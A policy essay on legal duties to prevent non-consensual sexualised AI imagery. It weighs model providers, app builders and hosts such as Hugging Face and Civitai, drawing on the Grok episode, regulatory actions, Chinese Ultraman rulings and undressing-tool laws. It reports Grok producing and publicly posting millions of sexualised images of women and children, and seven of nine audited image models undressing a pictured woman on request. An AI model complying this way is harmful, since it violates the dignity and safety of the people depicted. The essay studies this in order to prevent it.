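Grok has a public account on X, where users can ask it to alter a picture. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X offered users a feature for editing real photographs. Two days later Elon Musk, who controls both X and the company that makes Grok, posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. Users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly, and one woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" under a picture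 of herself.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The reporters used one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content in 525,000 of these images, then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41 per cent of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

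The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images made between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group counted 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, which scales up to about three million. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

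The centre counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so these are not counts of unlawful images. Neither group could establish who had consented. The numbers are still very large. Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 January, which considerably reduced the number of images. The following week it announced that nobody could ask Grok's account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that its separate app and website still let users make sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*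 reported that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the centre's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, and that pictures from deleted posts could still be opened at their direct addresses.

These half-measures support a duty on the provider fairly well. X fixed the public account but left two other routes to the same technology open. A safeguard in the model, or a filter shared by all three services, would have covered every route. Because one group was both provider and application builder, the episode can't show that the provider should act rather than the builder. It also shows that money and control don't guarantee that a provider will take care. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

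SpaceXSI blames the users. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports the company's statement that "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, that it promptly tightened its protections, and that people who try to make such material should be prosecuted. The users did wrong, but the company's changes in January cut the number of images within days, and it could have made those changes before the launch.

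### What the regulators did

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a case against X, according to its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission is examining whether X did this for Grok, including whether it submitted a special risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the platform. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The case was still pending on 3 December 2026, the day after the EU's separate ban on such AI systems began to apply.

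**United Kingdom.** Ofcom, the communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In February and March it audited X and Grok using its own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that it narrowed the case on 14 October to X's duties on illegal content. It dropped the part about protecting children from pornography after X fixed a weakness in its age checks that was not directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom had made no findings by then and promised another update before the end of the year.

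The British case also shows what can happen when a law regulates platforms but not models. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that makes a picture for one person, without searching the web, generally falls outside the Act unless the picture is pornographic, in which case the law requires age checks. Ofcom (2026) therefore said on 3 February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. It could pursue X for letting the pictures spread, but not xAI for making them. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, came much closer to examining the provider's choices when it opened an investigation into both companies the same day. That investigation covers Grok's development as well as its deployment, including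 whether the companies had appropriate safeguards against harmful images made from personal data.

**United States.** Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X, SpaceXSI and related companies on 23 November 2026 under state consumer protection laws. Virginia says that most major AI developers had designed their products to prevent sexualised images, whereas Grok's published instructions were to "assume good intent" and not to treat words such as "teenage" or "girl" as necessarily meaning that someone was under age. It also says that restricting the feature to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable". Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, an order against further violations, and the companies' gains from the alleged conduct. No court has yet ruled on these allegations, and there is a separate dispute over whether platform immunity blocks such claims.

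Part of Virginia's suit accuses the companies of misrepresenting their safeguards. That claim may work against a company that advertised its precautions, but it would be less useful against an open-weight provider that never promised any. Malaysia and Indonesia acted much faster than any of these authorities and temporarily blocked Grok in January.

### The provider can't see consent, licences or context

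Someone who asks for a picture of a woman in a swimsuit may be a stalker, or may work for the shop that sells the swimsuit and employs her. The provider sees the same request in both cases. If the law makes the provider responsible for telling them apart, its safest course is to refuse both, which also turns away lawful users.

This objection is persuasive for copyright and defamation but much weaker for intimate images, where a provider can base its decision on whether the person is identifiable. X eventually adopted such a rule, which refers to real people and revealing clothing but not to consent. A builder that has checked its customers' consent forms could ask the provider for an exception.

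A provider that lacks context also has to choose a default. If Virginia's account is right, Grok's instructions favoured making the picture when a person's age was in doubt. The company couldn't know how old each person was, but it could have instructed the model to refuse sexual requests when the person's age was unclear.

### Other people alter the model after release

The provider of an open-weight model can reasonably say that it didn't make the version that caused the harm, because somebody else downloaded the weights, trained them on pornography and uploaded the result. Holding the provider responsible for every later version might amount to a ban on open weights. Kamachee and colleagues don't want such a ban, because they value open models for spreading power more widely and allowing independent safety research.

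Supporters of this view would judge the provider by its precautions. Modification is so common that a developer should expect it and test for it, by fine-tuning its own model on sexual material before release and measuring how much effort this takes. The provider also decides whether to publish at all, and staged deployment would let it learn about misuse while it can still change the model. A duty like this is fairer than liability for every altered copy. Its effect would depend on whether filtering and other built-in safeguards survive fine-tuning, and the evidence on that is mixed. Wan's popularity among people who make sexual videos suggests that a provider can report a precaution and still achieve little.

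### Testing for child abuse material may be a crime

A provider can't test whether its model can produce sexual images of children by asking it for them, because a successful test would create the material that the law prohibits.

In the United States, the federal ban on possessing child sexual abuse material covers computer-generated images indistinguishable from those of a real child, as well as pictures altered to show an identifiable child. The statute gives a defence to someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. A systematic test of an image model could easily produce more than two, and the defence covers only possession. As of 2025, Congress had made no exemption for safety testing. A company's lawyers are unlikely to let staff rely on prosecutors leaving well-meaning testers alone.

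British law is at least as strict. Ofcom explains that it bans possessing synthetic images of this kind as well as making them. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would create a defence for testing. Ministers could authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to check whether models can generate such material, and the Internet Watch Foundation welcomed the plan. A small developer or independent researcher without authorisation would still risk prosecution.

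Providers can still check their models in several ways without generating illegal images. A provider can search its training data for known abuse images. The operator of a closed model can check whether its filter refuses a written request before the request reaches the image model. Developers can also test separately whether a model draws realistic children and whether it draws explicit adults, since a model that does both can probably combine them. For intimate images of adults, testers can use photographs of people who have agreed to it. Their consent matters in Britain, where creating or requesting such an image without consent has been a crime since 6 February 2026.

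None of these methods fully replaces a direct test, particularly for an open-weight model that strangers will fine-tune. A model that does not generate explicit images of adults on release may start to after a few hours of fine-tuning, but a developer who tries the same fine-tuning with explicit images of children commits a serious crime. A legislature that requires providers to prevent this material should therefore give them a lawful way to test for it, with strict controls on who tests and what happens to the images.

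## The view that application builders should carry the duty

People who would put the main duty on the application builder think it can write better rules than the model's provider, because it chose what the product is for, designed the interface and wrote the advertising. A provider's filter applies much the same rules to every business that uses the model, even though a homework app for ten-year-olds can block all nudity and an app that teaches anatomy to nurses can't.

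The builder also deals with users directly, so it sees what they ask for and what they get. It can close an account after the first attempt to digitally undress a stranger. If its business involves lawful sexual images, it can check ages and collect signed releases. California law already defines such a release. Under LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), or AB 621, consent means a plain-language agreement, signed by the person shown, with a general description of the material. That person can withdraw consent within three business days unless they had at least 72 hours to review the terms or their representative approved the agreement in writing.

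Some builders clearly intend the harm. The Crush AI websites turn one photograph of a real person into a video of them undressing, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. Even someone who thinks toolmakers should be held responsible only for wrongs they intend could accept that a business like that should have a duty.

A duty on builders would also leave general models free for lawful uses. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch has warned against making developers of open models liable for every conceivable misuse by others. The group fears this would paralyse independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). But that argument doesn't excuse developers from filtering their training data.

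### What providers require of builders by contract

Providers already leave much of the work of preventing prohibited content to builders. Their usage policies forbid sexual content involving children and intimate images made without consent, and the provider of a closed model can cut off a builder that breaks them. In November 2025 OpenAI suspended FoloToy, a toymaker in Singapore, after the US consumer group PIRG reported that the company's AI teddy bear had discussed sexual topics with testers. A court could hardly have acted so quickly against a foreign company, but OpenAI acted only after an outside group had tested the toy and published its findings.

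Contracts also settle who pays if someone sues, usually through an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses from a legal claim. Under OpenAI's business terms of November 2023, the company indemnified builders against claims that its service, including the training data, infringed intellectual property. Builders indemnified OpenAI against claims arising from their own applications or from breaches of its policies. This split is sensible because builders can't check what OpenAI trained on, and OpenAI doesn't design their apps.

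An indemnity can also give builders a reason to take precautions. In the same month, Microsoft offered to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of OpenAI models they used through its cloud service. To qualify, customers had to switch on certain filters and test their applications for infringing output, so a builder that skipped these steps would have to face a claim without Microsoft's help.

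These contract terms do little for a woman whose colleague has made a fake nude image of her, because she isn't a party to the contract and generally can't enforce it. An indemnity from a two-person company with no assets is worth little to the provider either. The provider also can't suspend a builder that runs a downloaded model on its own servers, as undressing services can do. Contracts therefore work best with established companies that use closed models, and those builders are probably the least likely to cause this kind of harm.

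### The Ultraman judgment

On 8 February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court in China held an application builder responsible for its use of another company's model. The defendant ran a website, called Tab in the judgment, that sold memberships and credits for making pictures. It sent users' requests to the other company's image model and had not trained one itself. The Chinese licensee of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, asked the site for a picture of the character and got one that closely resembled the original.

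The court found that the site had infringed the rights to copy and adapt the character. To decide whether the site was also at fault and owed damages, the court looked at its precautions under China's 2023 rules for generative AI services. The site had no channel for complaints, did not warn users against infringing other people's rights, and did not label its pictures as AI-generated.

These precautions are cheap, but none of them would have stopped the first picture. For future pictures, the court demanded more, ordering the site to filter well enough that ordinary prompts about the character no longer produced infringing pictures. The site had blocked the word "Ultraman" after the licensee sued, but it still drew a recognisable version when the court tried "Tiga", the name of one hero in the series. The court refused to order the site to delete Ultraman from the training data, because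 the site hadn't trained the model.

The licensee had asked for 300,000 yuan and received 10,000, about $1,400. The court explained that it did not want to burden a young industry too heavily. The case shows that a builder without access to the weights can reasonably be told to filter for a named character. It can't show that the builder was a better choice than the provider to carry the duty, because the licensee had not sued the provider.

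### Suits against undressing services

In August 2024, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sued the operators of 16 websites that made fake nude pictures of real people. City officials called the suit the first of its kind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024). The sites had received 200 million visits in the first half of that year. Their operators were in California, New Mexico, Britain and Estonia, according to The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*.

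The first judgment came almost ten months later. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) announced that Briver LLC, which the city accused of running two of the sites, had accepted a permanent ban on operating such services and agreed to pay $100,000. By February 2026, the city had served eight defendants and two had settled, Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026) in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. The city expected default judgments, which a court gives when a defendant doesn't respond, against at least three more, and was still trying to serve another. Eleven of the original sites had shut down, "at least in California".

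Closing eleven of sixteen sites is a good result for one city's lawyers, though Chiu's qualification suggests that some may still be accessible elsewhere. Chiu also told Mantzarlis that victims had almost no legal recourse, partly because it is nearly impossible to tell which website made a given picture. This is a strong reason to let public authorities enforce a duty to prevent.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, the company behind CrushAI, in Hong Kong in June 2025, seeking only to stop it from advertising on Meta's platforms. Meta said that Joy Timeline had repeatedly evaded its advertising review, and Indicator found that the network had placed thousands of advertisements on the platforms over the previous year. Meta has not announced an outcome. Even if it wins everything it asked for, the apps can keep operating and can advertise elsewhere.

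### Laws against undressing tools and abuse-image generators

Legislators have since written duties specifically for these services. The bill on abuse-image models that was before the British Parliament early in 2026 is now part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which also contains an offence for undressing tools. Minnesota's measure is *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606*.

| Law | What it covers | How it identifies the product | Maximum penalty or award | Status |
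|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 621 | Operating an undressing service, or knowingly or recklessly helping one | Its "primary purpose" is to create sexual deepfakes | $250,000 in statutory damages for each work, if malicious | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Minnesota, chapter 72 | Letting users make realistic nude images of identifiable people, or advertising a service that does | Any service, unless making the image requires the user's own technical skill | $500,000 for each access, download or use | Took effect 1 August 2026; on hold since 2 October |
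| England and Wales, undressing tools | Making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool | A reasonable person would consider it made or supplied for that use | Three years in prison | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| England and Wales, abuse-image generators | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator | Someone made or adapted it for that use | Five years in prison | No start date as of late August 2026 |

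AB 621 makes the operator of an undressing service directly responsible for the images, so a claimant doesn't have to show that the operator meant to help a particular user. The law presumes the operator knew that the person shown had not consented, unless the operator can produce that person's written consent. A notice telling users not to make such images is no defence. Public prosecutors can also seek $25,000 for each violation without proving that anyone was harmed, so four violations would cost $100,000, the same as Briver's settlement.

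The British offence for undressing tools is also hard to avoid with a disclaimer, because it depends on what a reasonable person would think in all the circumstances. Suppliers have a defence if they prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent images being made without consent. This could protect a service that makes sexual images of adults and carefully checks that they agreed. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduced guidance for the police in October, so the offence is probably too new to judge by its results.

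The offence for abuse-image generators is stricter because it has no defence for reasonable precautions and covers mere possession. Someone who keeps an adapter made for this purpose on a home computer would commit a crime before making any picture. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet explains that models optimised to create such images were not themselves illegal. The new offence would close that gap, but in late August the official text still marked it as prospective, meaning ministers had not yet brought it into force.

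### Builders that disappear or have no money

The most practical objection to the builder view is that many builders are hard to find or punish. A person with a rented server can open an undressing site in a few days, close it when a lawyer writes, and reopen it under another name. A California Legislature analysis of AB 621 described the main offenders as frequently "anonymous, overseas, or judgment-proof" (having nothing a court could take). The defendants whom San Francisco couldn't serve, or who never answered, fit this description.

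The usual reply is to target the companies that these services need. To make money, an undressing site needs customers and a way to charge them, so it depends on advertising and payment firms that have known addresses and a lot to lose. San Francisco traced some of the first ten sites that shut down by contacting the search engine or payment companies they used, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*.

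AB 621 turns this into a legal duty. A victim or public prosecutor can send evidence to any company whose services keep an undressing site running. The legislative analysis gives hosting providers, payment processors and content promoters as examples. If a company that receives evidence doesn't take all necessary steps to stop serving the site within 30 days, the law presumes that it knowingly or recklessly helped. Internet access providers are exempt where they only carry the traffic.

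This seems a fair use of notice. A card company can't inspect every picture its customers sell, but it can recognise a site with an "undress" button once somebody points it out. But 30 days is generous for a site that may need only a weekend to move. Payment firms may also drop lawful adult businesses to be safe. The primary-purpose test reduces that risk, because a firm can keep serving a business that mainly does something else.

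Authorities can also act through advertising and app stores. Minnesota's law forbids anyone to advertise an undressing service, which would cover the advertiser even if the service were beyond the state's reach. When Meta sued Joy Timeline, it said it would share information about such advertisements and accounts with other technology companies, Claims Journal (2025) reported. App stores review products before listing them, so they can stop some services before anyone uses them, but these reviews have not always worked. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, reported finding dozens of undressing apps in the Apple and Google stores, and both companies then removed some of them.

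Under British law, a director or manager who consents to the company's offence, or knowingly lets it happen, also commits the offence. That person would remain liable even if the company closed, although the police would still have to find them.

These measures can make an undressing business smaller and less profitable, but they do little about a free tool that somebody runs at home, which needs no customers or payment processor. They also show that a duty on builders often can't work without help from larger companies that know less about the product.

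### General products that do the same thing

A law aimed at services built to create sexual deepfakes can miss a general-purpose product, such as Grok, that produces the same images. The person depicted is no better off because the product has other uses. A test based on primary purpose might also help an undressing service avoid the law by adding a few innocent features and calling itself a photo editor, although a court could reject a crude attempt.

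Minnesota dealt with this by dropping the purpose test. Its law covers anyone who owns or controls a service that lets users make the images, including a model provider with its own app. One man had made fake nudes of 80 women in the state, and three victims supported the ban, according to MPR News' *Minnesota poised to become first in the nation with AI nudification ban* (2026). The bill passed the Senate 65 to 0 and the House 132 to 1. The one opponent argued that it didn't address the root cause.

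xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricts free speech. The US Justice Department supported the company. On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge also called the ban "a direct response to the unique harms" of the technology, as Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, reports.

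On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The court's one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it is hard to tell whether the judges doubted the whole law or only part of it.

The law has some weaknesses the legislature could fix. It makes no exception for consent, so it would stop an adult from using a simple app to make a nude picture of herself. It also has no express defence for a company that took good precautions. xAI says its Grok Imagine tool has "rigorous protections" against such images, but a user who got past them once could expose the company to a penalty of up to $500,000. A court might decide that a company doesn't "allow" what it has seriously tried to prevent, but a builder who relied on that would be taking a large risk.

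The scope of the exemption for technical skill is also unclear. It protects conventional photo-editing software, where the user does most of the work. Someone could argue that it also protects a complicated program for running downloaded models, even though a skilled user could set the program up once and then make hundreds of images with little effort.

The British defence of reasonable steps would solve much of the problem if a legislature combined it with Minnesota's broader coverage. The builder of a general image editor would then have to take precautions whatever the editor's main purpose, but would not automatically be liable for a single failure. The European Union's ban also covers general generators and makes a similar allowance for adequate safeguards. The combined rule would require more from the builder of a photo editor with ten million users than from the builder of a bar-chart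 program, because the reasonable steps depend on what the product can do and who uses it.

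## The view that model hosts should carry the duty

Many people alter image models, often anonymously, but those who want an audience mostly upload the results to a few well-known sites. People who would put the main duty on hosts therefore think regulators should concentrate on those sites. When a host removes an adapter, that adapter becomes harder to get for everyone who hasn't already downloaded it, including small app builders courts couldn't find.

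A host also sees a model again after somebody has altered it, which the original provider usually doesn't. Kamachee and colleagues describe a cycle in which people download a video model, modify it and upload their version for others to modify again. Uploaders have to describe their files so that other people can find them, and a host needs no technical skill to tell what an adapter is for if it is named after an actress and tagged with sexual terms.

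### Kraakman's conditions for gatekeeper liability

The law professor Reinier Kraakman examined duties of this kind in *Gatekeepers* (1986). A gatekeeper, in Kraakman's sense, is a private party that can disrupt a wrong by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer, as an accountant can by refusing to approve false accounts. Making gatekeepers liable works best under four conditions:

- Practicable penalties on the wrongdoers don't deter serious misconduct.
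- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
- Gatekeepers can prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
- Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Intimate images made without consent clearly meet the condition about deterrence, since victims often can't find out who made them. Copyright infringement meets it less well, because someone selling infringing T-shirts has to deal with the public, so the copyright owner can usually trace them. Whether the other conditions are met depends on how hosts behave and how easily people can do without a host.

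### How much passes through a few sites

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, collected the records of every model on Civitai that its creator had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Four-fifths were adapters. Some of the models reproduced people who were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

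These figures don't show how many intimate images people made. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images, and a likeness can have innocent uses. About 15 per cent of the models were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2 per cent "nude", but Civitai prohibited suggestive portrayals of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags.

The uploads came from 2,804 accounts. Half of those had shared only one such model, but one account had uploaded 975. A host could therefore remove a lot of material by banning a few people, though they could return with new accounts.

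Hawkins and colleagues also labelled by hand 15,349 variants of two popular model families, using their names and descriptions, to find those that reproduced a real person. Of these, 96 per cent depicted women.

| Variants examined | Hugging Face: total | Hugging Face: real people | Civitai: total | Civitai: real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 3,872 | 11 (0.3%) | 7,119 | 799 (11%) |
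| Flux | 1,286 | 186 (14.5%) | 3,072 | 1,085 (35%) |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the Civitai sample contained only adapters and the two sites count downloads differently. Still, Civitai had almost ten times as many of these models. The sites' rules may explain part of the gap, since Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represented, whereas Civitai mainly restricted the example pictures visitors could see. The balance has probably shifted since Civitai banned likeness models in May 2025. Users then copied over 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

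Kamachee and colleagues, relying partly on earlier research, describe Civitai as by far the most prominent site for models specialised for sexual video, a field where Alibaba's Wan models dominate. Civitai reported that people used the site to train 446,000 adapters of all kinds in 2024.

None of this research counts models that people exchange in private groups, so it supports only the claim that public distribution is concentrated. That concentration matters most for casual users who wouldn't know where else to look.

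### Storing, recommending and running a model

Hosts do several different things, and the case for a duty is stronger for some than for others.

A host that only stores a model can see its name, description, example pictures and download count, but not how people use it after downloading it. It can reasonably remove files plainly meant for abuse and close the accounts of people who keep uploading them. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts also require evidence of consent before accepting any model that depicts a real person.

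Hosts also recommend models, by featuring them on a homepage or ranking them in search results, and so help them reach an audience. Checking featured models takes much less work than checking every model hosted, because a homepage has room for only a few dozen. Refusing to promote a doubtful model is also milder than deleting it, because people who know its name can still find it.

Some hosts also run models for visitors. Hugging Face's Spaces are small web applications, usually free demonstrations, that let people use a model in a browser. The author of a Space writes its code, but Hugging Face provides the infrastructure. A visitor who wants to undress a colleague in a photograph no longer needs a graphics card or technical knowledge. This makes Hugging Face much more like an application builder than a library, and it should have a similar duty to take precautions.

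### The audit of Hugging Face's demos

In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) investigated Spaces on behalf of AI Forensics, a European non-profit. On 25 June 2026 they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories. They then used a language model to look for filters in the source code of the nearly 500 Spaces that produced images or video. Only 3 per cent of these showed signs of checking the output, and none checked the user's words or uploaded pictures.

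This covers only filters that the Spaces' creators had written into the code, and the language model may have misread some of it. A model could still refuse because of its training. The researchers therefore asked nine models that powered leading image-editing Spaces, in plain words, to make a clothed woman topless, using an AI-generated picture to avoid harming anyone. Seven complied. One picture and one request can't show how often these models would comply in general, but the researchers didn't need any trick to get the result. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request.

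To find out what visitors want, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces, without advertising them as sexual. Visitors got an error message instead of a picture, while the researchers logged each request. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A language model classified these, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

The model classified 73 per cent of the requests, or about 790, as sexual. Of those, 83 per cent were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 95 per cent of the people targeted were women. The model classified 6.7 per cent of the sexual requests, roughly 50, as targeting a minor. Only 3.6 per cent of requests involved recognisable public figures.

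Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 per cent a lower bound because their Spaces weren't marketed for sexual use. That seems too confident. Every request failed, so some visitors may have tried again in different words, and removing duplicates wouldn't catch those repeats. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded nothing that would identify users, so they can't tell how many people made the requests. They also don't know how many of the pictures showed real people. But even if the true share were half as large, more than a third of the requests to an ordinary-looking photo editor would be sexual, and the host would have good reason to expect misuse.

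### Hugging Face's policy and response

Hugging Face already forbids sexual content created without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. It also expects uploaders to reduce the risk of misuse before they upload, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. In practice the company has left much of the work of preventing misuse to uploaders. In *Illegal or restricted content*, after complaints about one Space, a staff member, no-mad, told its author to add guardrails because "as the provider of the service, you are responsible" for keeping it lawful.

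Enforcement against stored models has also been patchy. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that in July 2025 journalists sent Hugging Face links to adapters for making fake pornography of celebrities. Hugging Face removed only some of them and didn't ban the most active uploaders. Almost a year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described an account with more than a dozen adapters for making fake nudes of prominent figures in and around politics. Most of the uploaders from the earlier investigation still appeared to have accounts.

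This suggests that Kraakman's condition about incentives is met, at least for Hugging Face. Its rules have been good enough for years, but breaking them has had few consequences. Hosts can enforce a rule better when they make it a priority. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai designed to make photorealistic depictions of minors.

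On 30 July 2026, two days after AI Forensics published its audit, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive. In her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), she asked how the company reviews Spaces before they become public, how many it had found that could make such images, and how many it had removed. According to press reports cited in the letter, Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It had also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform wasn't technically possible. Hassan asked whether it had tried, and what had prevented it. She set a deadline of 20 August, but Hugging Face doesn't appear to have published a reply.

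France's children's commissioner, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and the police reporting service Pharos, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

Hugging Face may be right that one filter couldn't cover every Space, since authors write their own code and the applications do very different things. But not every Space needs a filter. Hugging Face could require one in every image editor and stop running those that don't have one. An update of 5 August to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can make intimate images of people without their consent. The group ran it on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could. Hugging Face operates the platform, so it should be able to do at least as much as a non-profit working from outside.

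### The Hangzhou Ultraman judgments

A Chinese court has held a site liable over an adapter that a user made. The Ultraman licensee that won the Guangzhou case also sued Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology, whose platform let people train adapters, share them and generate pictures with them. Users trained an adapter on uploaded pictures of Ultraman, and others could then use it to draw the character. The platform displayed Ultraman pictures and adapters on its homepage, under "Recommendations" and "IP Works".

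The company argued that it supplied a neutral tool with many lawful uses, that users had provided all the Ultraman pictures, and that it removed infringing material when notified, according to CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co., Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*.

On 25 September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court accepted part of this. It held that the platform had not infringed the copyright directly and did not necessarily have to check in advance everything that users uploaded or generated. But the platform was liable for helping users infringe, because it should have known what they were doing and had not taken reasonable care. China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025) sets out the reasons:

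- The platform had adapted open-source models for particular uses and earned money from memberships. Given its business and the cost of prevention, the court expected it to understand how people used its service better than the supplier of the underlying model could.
- Ultraman is famous, and infringing pictures were plainly visible on the homepage and on the adapters' covers.
- The output of an image model is normally hard to predict, but an adapter reproduces the same character reliably. Other users could also reuse it, so the platform should have foreseen that infringement would spread.
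- The platform's terms said that it would not review uploads. It began blocking material and checking for infringement only after the lawsuit, which showed that it could have done so earlier.

The point about predictability is especially useful because a host can foresee quite well what people will make with an adapter for one character, while a provider can't foresee every picture a general-purpose model will make.

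The court ordered the platform to delete the infringing pictures and adapters, stop offering those adapters and take effective measures against further infringement, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026). It awarded 30,000 yuan (about $4,200), a tenth of what the licensee had sought. The licensee appealed, arguing that the platform had also competed unfairly. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court rejected that argument and upheld the judgment on 30 December 2024, according to Hogan Lovells.

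A later case shows what a platform can do to avoid liability. A user named Li had trained and published an adapter for Medusa, a character from a Chinese animated series. In *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, decided in November 2025, a Shanghai court held Li liable but cleared the platform. The platform had warned users, provided a way to complain, removed the infringing adapters promptly and updated its screening. MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026) reports that a higher court upheld the result.

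These courts required reasonable precautions, which is a sensible standard for a host that can't prevent every upload. But their reasoning doesn't fully apply to intimate images. A moderator can recognise Ultraman at a glance but won't recognise an ordinary woman whose former partner has uploaded an adapter of her face. If liability depended on the victim's fame, the people least able to protect themselves would get the least help. A host would have to look for other signs, such as sexual example pictures, or ask the uploader for proof of consent.

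### Millions of files

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces. One person spending five minutes on each model would need more than 100 years of full-time work to check them all. A small host run by volunteers could never do this, and a strict duty might leave only the largest companies able to host models.

But most models on Hugging Face don't make images. When Hawkins and colleagues did their research, just over 50,000 of the site's roughly 1.2 million models turned text into images. Checking each of those for five minutes would take one person about two years. If their number has grown as fast as the site, it would now take about five years. That is a modest expense for a company with annualized revenue of about $100 million in June 2026, and a host could reduce it by starting with models that many people download. Three researchers labelled more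 than 15,000 models for one paper.

Simple searches would still produce many false alarms. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face in January 2026 for five words that people often use as code for abusive material, and got over 26,000 results. The words also have innocent uses, so a person would have to check the results before the host deleted anything.

Uploaders can respond by choosing vaguer names, though an adapter that moderators can't find by searching is also hard for most other visitors to find. Some people will share the real names in private groups, but the adapter will probably reach fewer users.

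### Weights don't show what a model is for

Nobody can tell what an adapter is for from its weights, and running it shows only what it can do. A host that deleted every model capable of making a nude picture of a real person would have to delete many ordinary image editors, judging by the seven that complied in the AI Forensics test.

Hosts can judge purpose from other evidence. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* prohibits projects designed for making intimate images without consent, and GitHub looks at how a project is configured and marketed to decide whether it breaks the rule. The adapters that Transformer found in 2026 had filenames that gave both a real person's name and the pornographic image model they were meant to work with, a combination with no plausible innocent purpose.

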